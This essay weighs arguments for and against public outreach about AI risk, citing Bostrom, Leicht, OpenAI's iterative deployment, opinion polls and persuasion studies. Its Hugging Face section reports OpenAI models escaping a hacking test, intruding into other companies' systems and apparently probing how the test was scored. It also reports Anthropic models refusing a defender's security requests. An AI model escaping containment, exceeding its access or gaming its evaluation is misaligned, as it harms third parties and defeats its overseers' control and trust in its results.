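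Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He hoped that investigating most kinds of risk would reduce them on balance, but he did not claim to have shown this. He also did not try to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of information. His paper gives campaigners a reason to choose their words and audience carefully, but it does not show that they should keep quiet.

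### Rules that tie the wrong hands

The worry about bad policy begins with how little anyone knows about which rules would work. In 2017 Freitas-Groff asked whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach, and he collected four answers against it:

1. Nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so campaigners had little to ask for.
2. Regulation could tie the hands of ethical developers and leave bad actors to build AI, much as industries move to countries with fewer rules.
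3. Almost all the harm lay in the future, so working on AI safety was like working on climate change in 1900.
4. As for lethal autonomous weapons, a problem that already existed, it was not clear how harmful they were.

He was only partly persuaded. He thought that the main developers could coordinate more, that governments could regulate some existing weapons without banning them, and that institutions built for those purposes might be useful later. He also doubted that involving the public would backfire. Confrontational outreach might polarise people, but he saw no reason why careful, friendly outreach had to.

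The comparison with 1900 is now out of date, because people can already see AI doing harm. Campaigners also have more to ask for now, including outside tests before release. The answer about ethical developers has held up better, though its strength depends on whom a rule covers. If one country's law slows down careful companies, less careful companies elsewhere may gain on them. A treaty that bound everybody would avoid this, which is why PauseAI wants one. But a frightened legislature can pass a national law by itself, while a treaty needs rival countries to agree.

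People who invest in AI make the same argument about China. In a June 2023 essay, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called fear of AI a moral panic and complained that people were using it to demand new restrictions. He argued that the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI instead of the United States and its allies, and that American companies should be free to build as fast as they could. According to Transformer, he has also dismissed efforts to communicate the risks as "propaganda".

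Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so rules that slowed those companies down could cost it a lot of money. That is a good reason to check his claims but not to reject them, since people without such investments made much the same argument to Freitas-Groff. The argument needs an estimate of how much a given rule would delay a developer. Publishing test results would delay a company far less than a ban on training new models, so a rival would gain correspondingly less.

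### Movements and moving targets

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement would make AI policy worse even if it never helped a rival. He objects to donors and organisations deliberately building a mass constituency, because he thinks this would put at risk AI safety's two advantages, genuine public support and the credibility of its experts.

Leicht describes movements as people who commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and who measure success by whether they get what they demanded. Changing the demand can feel like betrayal and split the group. But useful AI policy changes with the technology. It depends on how good Chinese models are, how computing power is split between training models and running them, and which stage of training produces new abilities. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading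 model of 2023, or around a limit of about 10²⁵ arithmetical operations for training a model, Leicht says their demand would have been basically unworkable by 2025. Smaller requests, such as whistleblower protection, are not exciting enough to rally a crowd.

Leicht's main comparison is with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one policy. He argues that nobody could have moved them to another issue, citing the UK Independence Party's poor performance after the referendum. This example looks weaker now that Nigel Farage, the party's former leader, has gathered much of the same coalition around migration and the complaint that elites thwarted Brexit. Movements can evidently take up new demands, but they may do so because the demands are popular, and Leicht wants policies that work, which may not be popular.

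Campaigners for AI safety also have no good way to tell whether they are succeeding, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. Leicht adds that some apparent victories might do harm, such as when companies stop releasing advanced models and use them only internally. Protesters might well celebrate this, although it is close to the secret development that Kokotajlo fears.

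Some demands should stay relevant for longer than Leicht allows. A limit on training operations suits only one way of building AI, whereas the power to halt a dangerous project would be useful however companies built their systems. However, politicians can more easily satisfy broad demands with empty measures. Leicht expects a legislator who hears only that people want AI regulated to choose the easiest rule, and supporters with no technical knowledge may not notice if that rule achieves little.

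### Capture by other causes

Leicht doubts that anyone can build a movement of people who care about loss of control, because the arguments are too complicated. Organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general, and whose demands are simpler. Whenever the leaders could not explain what supporters of AI safety should do next, the movement would adopt those simpler demands. Leicht expects this to be especially likely in the populist run-up to the 2028 American elections.

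Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed moratorium on data centres partly fits this prediction, though people living near data centres would probably have objected to them anyway. A cause can also become partisan. One reader of Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration, and that campaigners should appeal to conservatives' own priorities.

### Support that looks manufactured

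Leicht's most distinctive objection is that organising the public can make its real opinions count for less. In 2025 Congress considered a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht credits the vote to popular opposition, which reached the senators through the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good response.

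Leicht thinks that if AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the telephone calls back to those donors and dismissed them as astroturfing (an organised campaign passed off as spontaneous). Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could link to the major funders. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht says its efforts were tiny beside Bannon's.

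Some organisers have told Leicht that a vote counts the same whoever persuaded the voter. He answers that politicians do not much care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but listen to them as a sign of what millions of other people think. He thinks activists whom donors have put in place are a weak sign of that.

The Senate vote is good evidence that public opinion can defeat a bill without help from a safety movement. Leicht is guessing about what would have happened if such a movement had been involved. ControlAI organises quite openly, and many British lawmakers still backed its campaign. Politicians may care less about who pays for a campaign than Leicht fears, at least when nobody is funding the other side.

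### Guilt by association

Most people know little about AI safety, so they will judge the whole field by its most visible supporters. Leicht recalls the damage Sam Bankman-Fried did, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud, and expects protests to attract even more coverage. A movement would also need allies with more extreme views, and opponents would quote their worst remarks against everyone else.

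Leicht acknowledges research on other movements, including environmental protest, that suggests radical groups can help moderates. This works only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks the AI safety field would not meet this condition, since the same donors would probably fund both the protesters and the policy researchers.

Bostrom had described a related problem, which he called a signalling hazard. When a subject attracts cranks, able researchers may avoid it to protect their reputations, and society learns less about it. The events of 2023 are a partial counterexample, because hundreds of scientists and other public figures were still willing to sign the extinction statement only months after Yudkowsky's far more drastic article appeared in TIME.

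### Narrow groups

Leicht would prefer a variety of small organisations, each speaking for one group of people or on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers whose jobs are at risk, or artists concerned about copyright. A single-issue group gives other causes less to take over and does not have to keep revising a grand platform. If it blunders, few people will blame AI safety researchers. He also wants the field's funders to distance themselves clearly from any attempt to build a mass movement.

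This plan risks the astroturfing that he himself warned against. Suppose AI safety donors funded groups of artists, workers and parents because those groups were useful to AI safety. If a journalist found out, the groups would look more deceptive than PauseAI, whose purpose is clear from its name. To be credible, the groups would have to let their members set the aims, but the members might then stop campaigning once they got what they wanted. For example, an artists' group that won payment for the use of its members' work would have no particular reason to campaign for controls on superintelligence.

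Narrow groups therefore seem best suited to measures that serve two purposes. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers in AI companies helps employees who report copyright theft as well as those who report dangerous experiments. Narrow groups are less suited to an international treaty, which no single group needs for its own ends.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Some critics fear that alarm will also produce violence. The obvious case is the April 2026 attack on Altman's house, in which a petrol bomb set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company. Prosecutors say he went to the company's headquarters after the attack, struck the glass doors with a chair,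 and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

Police found Moreno-Gama with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". It called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. It also discussed "our impending extinction", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

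If the allegations are true, at least one person used the danger of extinction to justify an attempted killing. Someone who thinks that everyone will die unless a company stops may come to regard killing its chief executive as the lesser evil. Bostrom noted in 2011 that a vivid description can set off psychological processes that a dry account of the same thing would not, and called this an evocation hazard. But showing that alarm makes violence more common would require comparing rates of violence among people who had and had not heard the warnings. A very large number of people have heard them, and one man's alleged crime is weak evidence about the rest.

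Moreno-Gama's lawyer said his client was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If the lawyer is right, Moreno-Gama may have become violent because of his illness, with the warnings influencing only his choice of target. It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had telephoned his hotel on his behalf.

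Moreno-Gama's history does not clearly support or refute Transformer's reply that organised politics gives angry people a peaceful outlet. He had access to such an outlet through PauseAI's online forum, which he joined about two years before the attack, but he posted little there. PauseAI said he had no role in the group. None of his messages contained an explicit call for violence, although PauseAI said that one had been "ambiguous".

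Many people who showed no interest in extinction were angry too. Strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about the attack, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. Transformer compares this with the public response to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, which had nothing to do with AI. Within two days of the petrol bomb, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

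The attack gives some support to Leicht's point about guilt by association. Fortune called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, and both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, had to condemn violence they had not encouraged. Altman responded more mildly, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asking people to tone down both their rhetoric and their tactics.

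Leicht's advice might not have spared the field this embarrassment. Moreno-Gama was at most on the edge of a movement, and anyone can read warnings about extinction in a scholarly book or a statement signed by scientists. Experts could keep such warnings from everyone who might misuse them only by not publishing them at all, which Leicht does not ask for.

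## The case for learning from released systems

OpenAI and some independent researchers think people learn more about AI by using AI systems and seeing where they fail than from what others tell them. On this view, gradual release prepares society better than warnings do. Supporters and critics of early outreach both tend to assume that people learn about AI from what others tell them.

### OpenAI's argument

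OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, is the usual statement of this policy, known as iterative deployment. OpenAI reasoned that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan well without experience of systems in use. If companies release weaker systems first, people and institutions have time to see the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low". Developers also learn from each release, whereas a company that kept everything back until it had built AGI might get only one chance to handle it correctly.

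Using early versions of a technology shows people what it does, which addresses half of Collingridge's dilemma. But it worsens the other half, because a technology is harder to control once many people use it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so a government that discovered a serious harm now would have to restrict something that a large part of the world already uses.

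Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traces OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights the company was nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to discover the policy. GPT-2 is a good example of experience correcting an exaggerated fear, but it provides much less evidence about far more capable models.

OpenAI did not present release as a substitute for warnings. In 2023 it promised to act as if the risks of AGI were existential, and called for public consultation on major decisions. It also expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical points, an idea the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed in September 2026. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It did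 not say how to tell when that had happened, and a company that makes its money from releases has a reason to decide that it has not. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning from use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

People can also learn only so much from using a chatbot. Someone who uses one every day learns that it writes fluently and sometimes invents references, but not whether a more capable system would hide its goals from its developers. Many users don't even learn what current systems can do. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense", which weakens the argument that people will learn what AI can do by using it.

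### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also favour learning from use, but reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society much as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit from it. According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but people used it for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

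Slow adoption leaves time for failures to come to light, including some that a general warning about AI would not expose. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had used information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

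Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. This argument is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, since it would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think that better AI will make it easier to detect.

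Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also want more research on risks, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better public knowledge of AI. They object that fear of superintelligence pushes governments towards "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. A single leak can defeat that policy, and a flaw in one widely used model affects every product built on it. Under nonproliferation, fewer outside researchers can study the best systems, and governments pay less attention to ordinary defences.

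This counts against some warnings more than others. A campaign for strict licensing or a ban on publishing model weights would conflict with their plan. Kokotajlo is very worried about superintelligence, but his plan to open unreleased models to outside researchers would spread knowledge in much the way they want. So alarm can weaken resilience when it leads to centralised control, but it need not have that result.

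*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal, because later effects could still be abrupt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the same institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk. But they think restrictions can delay general access to a dangerous ability by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the best ones.

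They also admit that the American government has done little with the time it has had. Both camps support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the two authors could point to no concrete federal action on any of them, even though Americans had by then been using ChatGPT for about three and a half years. Their explanation is that resilience needs many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company alone. Gradual release can give institutions time to prepare, but it does not make them prepare, and advocates of outreach would say that it is up to voters to do that.

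### What ChatGPT set off

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. No campaign about AI had reached nearly as many people. Anyone could test ChatGPT on questions from their own job and see what it got wrong. When the open letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared in March 2023, many readers already had some idea of what the writers feared.

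ChatGPT's success also changed what rival companies did. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation, according to CNBC. That month The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unveiled one for its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google.

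Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to keep it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had since begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. This is unusually direct evidence that one company's releases can affect another's, because a cautious company was explaining its own decision. It also suggests that ChatGPT sped up the release of chatbots more than their invention, since at least two rivals already had one.

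Microsoft's chatbot shows how hard it is to separate the benefit from the harm. Within about a week of its launch, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Narayanan and Kapoor list this among failures that seem obvious in hindsight but that nobody caught in testing, and they infer that the developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. The episode taught the public something true about AI and did little harm. But Microsoft had launched the product while competing with Google, and a company in less of a hurry might have tested longer conversations first.

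Karnofsky's worry that warnings leave people half persuaded applies at least as strongly to releases. A popular product demonstrates AI's power more convincingly than any conversation, and shows investors that customers will pay. Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that competition over the weak chatbots of 2023 was safer than the same competition starting later with stronger ones. That answer holds only if the competition brought the stronger systems forward by less time than society gained to prepare.

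### What ordinary users can see

Iterative deployment assumes that the public gets to use roughly what the companies have built. In 2026 this became less true. President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in June Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, over fears that hackers would use them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, at first only to businesses, so that they could deal with weaknesses in their systems (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

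By November, ordinary customers could buy models close to the best. OpenAI included GPT-6.2 Astra in its regular paid plans, with extra filters on cybersecurity requests, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and kept Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations that passed its checks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Mythos.

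An ordinary user can therefore see how well the newest models write code or prepare slides, but has to rely on others' accounts of the abilities that worry governments most. For those abilities, iterative deployment has come to resemble expert persuasion, because selected institutions do the learning instead of the public. Altman allowed for this in April when he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

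A good argument for the restrictions is that they let banks and software companies repair weaknesses before criminals get the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such extra time can help defenders. But the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that focusing on who gets access could divert money from those repairs and leave power with a few companies and agencies.

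### The Hugging Face incident

The most dangerous AI abilities are out of public view, so people have learned about them largely from accidents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible.

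Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well the models could hack, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and another was a more capable, unreleased model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the models seemed to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

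OpenAI disclosed more under pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, were among those who asked for a fuller account, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also said its models had got into four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Technical reports followed in late August.

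The public learned that AI models could carry out a serious attack on a real company with little human direction, and that a leading developer had failed to contain them. The meaning of the incident was less clear. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that talk of a rogue AI took attention away from the people who had switched off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations, which could also be true. OpenAI said in July that the models had been after the answers to their test, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

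Gradual release could hardly have taught people any of this. Customers would never have used the prototype, and the version of Sol they could buy had safeguards that the tested one lacked. The public found out when it did because the victim noticed the attack and published what it knew. OpenAI says its security team had also detected the activity, so the company might have disclosed the attack anyway, but nobody can be sure how soon or in how much detail.

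One part of the story supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused because the requests looked dangerous, so the company turned to a freely available Chinese model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders need access to near-best tools within hours or even minutes. Attackers can download the same free models, so wide access helps only if defenders make better use of it than attackers do.

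Toner wanted companies to show how they use AI internally, as well as how they test products before release. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, might have required some of this. Two representatives introduced it on 23 July and cited the incident, although their draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and to report certain dangerous events. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a structured test.

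## How outreach changes beliefs and priorities

Supporters and critics of early outreach both assume it would make people worried enough to act, but disagree about whether that would be good. Few researchers have tested this assumption. Most of their studies are small, and the researchers usually question participants within minutes of warning them.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed, so Soares helped to assess his own talk.

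Before and after the event, attendees were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Most of the 89 (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. The median answer still rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

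Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. Two people are too few to support any explanation. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people whom Soares had just persuaded might have remembered knowing less than they actually had.

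Everyone in the audience, including the newcomers, had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, and 70% of 1,001 American voters did in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that commissions polls on AI. The result from the talk is therefore weak evidence about people who would never attend one, and they are the people mass outreach has to reach.

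Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Some attendees may have raised their estimates out of politeness, or because the first survey made them think. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the answers of the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. The second survey came right after the event, so it measured a change over about an hour. A more informative study would offer seats by lottery and survey both winners and losers a month later.

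### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested written warnings on 100 Americans. He recruited 20 of them from among his friends and family and paid the other 80 through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' concerns;
- an explanation of how an AI system might take its goals too literally and seek power to achieve them;
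- an analogy meant to convey what superintelligence would be like;
- a story in which people gradually lose control.

Wilson then asked participants how the reading had changed their views. Of those who responded, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

Everyone in the study read a warning, so there is no comparison with people who read something else. Wilson also asked readers to judge how their views had changed, instead of recording their opinions before and after. A person who has just read three minutes of warnings, perhaps written up by a friend, can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The 79% is best understood as the share of people willing to say that a text had affected them.

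The gradual story produced the largest average change and the text about literal goals the smallest, but the differences among the four could be due to chance. Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 for concern and mistakenly interprets it as a moderate impact from the reading. The statistic, Cohen's *f*, compares how far apart the four texts' average scores were with how much readers of the same text differed. It can suggest that one text worked better than another, but not how well any of them worked compared with reading nothing.

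Wilson had concluded from conversations with sceptical friends that most of them had never understood the arguments, rather than having rejected them. His study measured concern and support, so it cannot show whether three minutes of reading improved participants' understanding. The Harvard survey did not measure understanding either. This gap matters because Karnofsky, for example, expects trouble from people who are alarmed but cannot explain how the danger would arise.

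In an earlier study, from 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed American and Dutch participants news items about extinction from AI and compared their answers before and after. Awareness rose, as one would expect when the subject was still new to most people. Awareness is among the easiest things to raise, and perhaps the easiest to lose, because someone who has just watched a report about AI and extinction will probably think of AI when a researcher next mentions extinction.

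### Extinction and present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published much larger experiments in 2025. They tested whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now, the concern that had led some people to ask Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe. Across three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits.

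Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the groups should have been otherwise alike, and the headlines are the likely cause of any difference between them. Neither the Harvard survey nor Wilson's pilot can support a causal conclusion.

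This is good evidence that Bengio's critics were wrong about readers, but they could still be right about newspapers and legislatures. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, while an editor has one front page and a committee has a limited number of hearings. A headline is also a very weak form of outreach, and a change in someone's answers right after reading one may not last until the next day.

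### Why extinction messages may fail to mobilise

People can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warning people about extinction usually has this result, gives three psychological reasons, and recommends talking about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, and their two co-authors work elsewhere.

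People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, so a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth. Progress could speed up sharply if AI systems help build better AI systems, but most people find this scenario unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one, but they also make the danger look like fiction.

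All three arguments come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues call their application to AI "inferential" and say that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They answer that many viewers in 1983 had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War and could relate the film to their own experience. This explains why the film felt real to them, but not why a film full of death failed to trigger the defences that terror management theory predicts.

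Only one part of their case is based on a test of messages about AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, extinction was the lowest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

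These forced choices can rank messages but cannot show how well any of them works. A message about extinction could come last even if it would persuade a third of respondents to sign a petition, as long as messages about jobs and other themes would persuade slightly more. Respondents also only predicted what they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, whose score rose to about zero when the researchers left out a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

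The test provides fair evidence that an American campaign with room for one short message should not make that message about extinction. It does not show that people reject the subject when they have more time to consider it. Most of the newcomers at Harvard became more worried after an hour of discussion, although by attending they had shown more interest than the average person.

Job loss also has a drawback as a campaign theme. People in focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI, but they rarely thought of it as a political matter and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The messages about children varied least in effectiveness, so a campaigner who chose that theme would depend less on finding the right words.

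Concern about jobs is no more common than concern about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% are also concerned about loss of control, both in their own survey and in others going back to 2023. If that is right, a lack of worry does not explain why extinction messages do badly. People may not see how a petition would help.

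### The pace of AI

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

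Others have asked about the pace of AI in different ways. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between slowing AI development down and speeding it up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll that offered a choice between careful development and a fast advance to stay ahead of countries like China. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the results of a February survey, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a May survey by YouGov for The Economist.

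| Poll | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Voters | Prefer to slow AI development down | 72% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Prefer careful development | About 80% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Americans | AI development is moving too fast | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

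The table's figures of 72% for 2023 and 64% for 2026 can't be compared directly, because the two polls asked different questions and one surveyed voters while the other surveyed all adults. Someone may think that AI is moving too fast and still not want to slow it down, perhaps because they expect China to carry on.

The answer options also matter. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's results leave almost no room for unsure answers. With unsure respondents included, the share saying "too fast" barely moved, from 63% in Pew's February poll to 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. With them excluded, it fell from 75% to 65%. Neither comparison establishes a real change, because nobody knows what Pew's unsure respondents would have said if pressed.

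Polls about jobs vary in the same way. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten did. Nearly eight in ten told Bentley University and Gallup that AI would reduce jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor. That figure may be higher because a decade gives AI more time to eliminate jobs.

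Tracking changes in opinion requires asking similar samples the same question repeatedly. Bentley and Gallup do this every year. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another series, which began with 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and asked 1,320 adults the same core questions that summer.

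### How high AI ranks

Every month Gallup asks about a thousand Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The results have no separate category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup (2026), this category got less than 0.5% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. In July, less than 0.5% meant fewer than about six people out of 1,200. The latest figures, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, are 1% for both August and September. With so few people involved, this could be a real increase or just a handful of extra answers.

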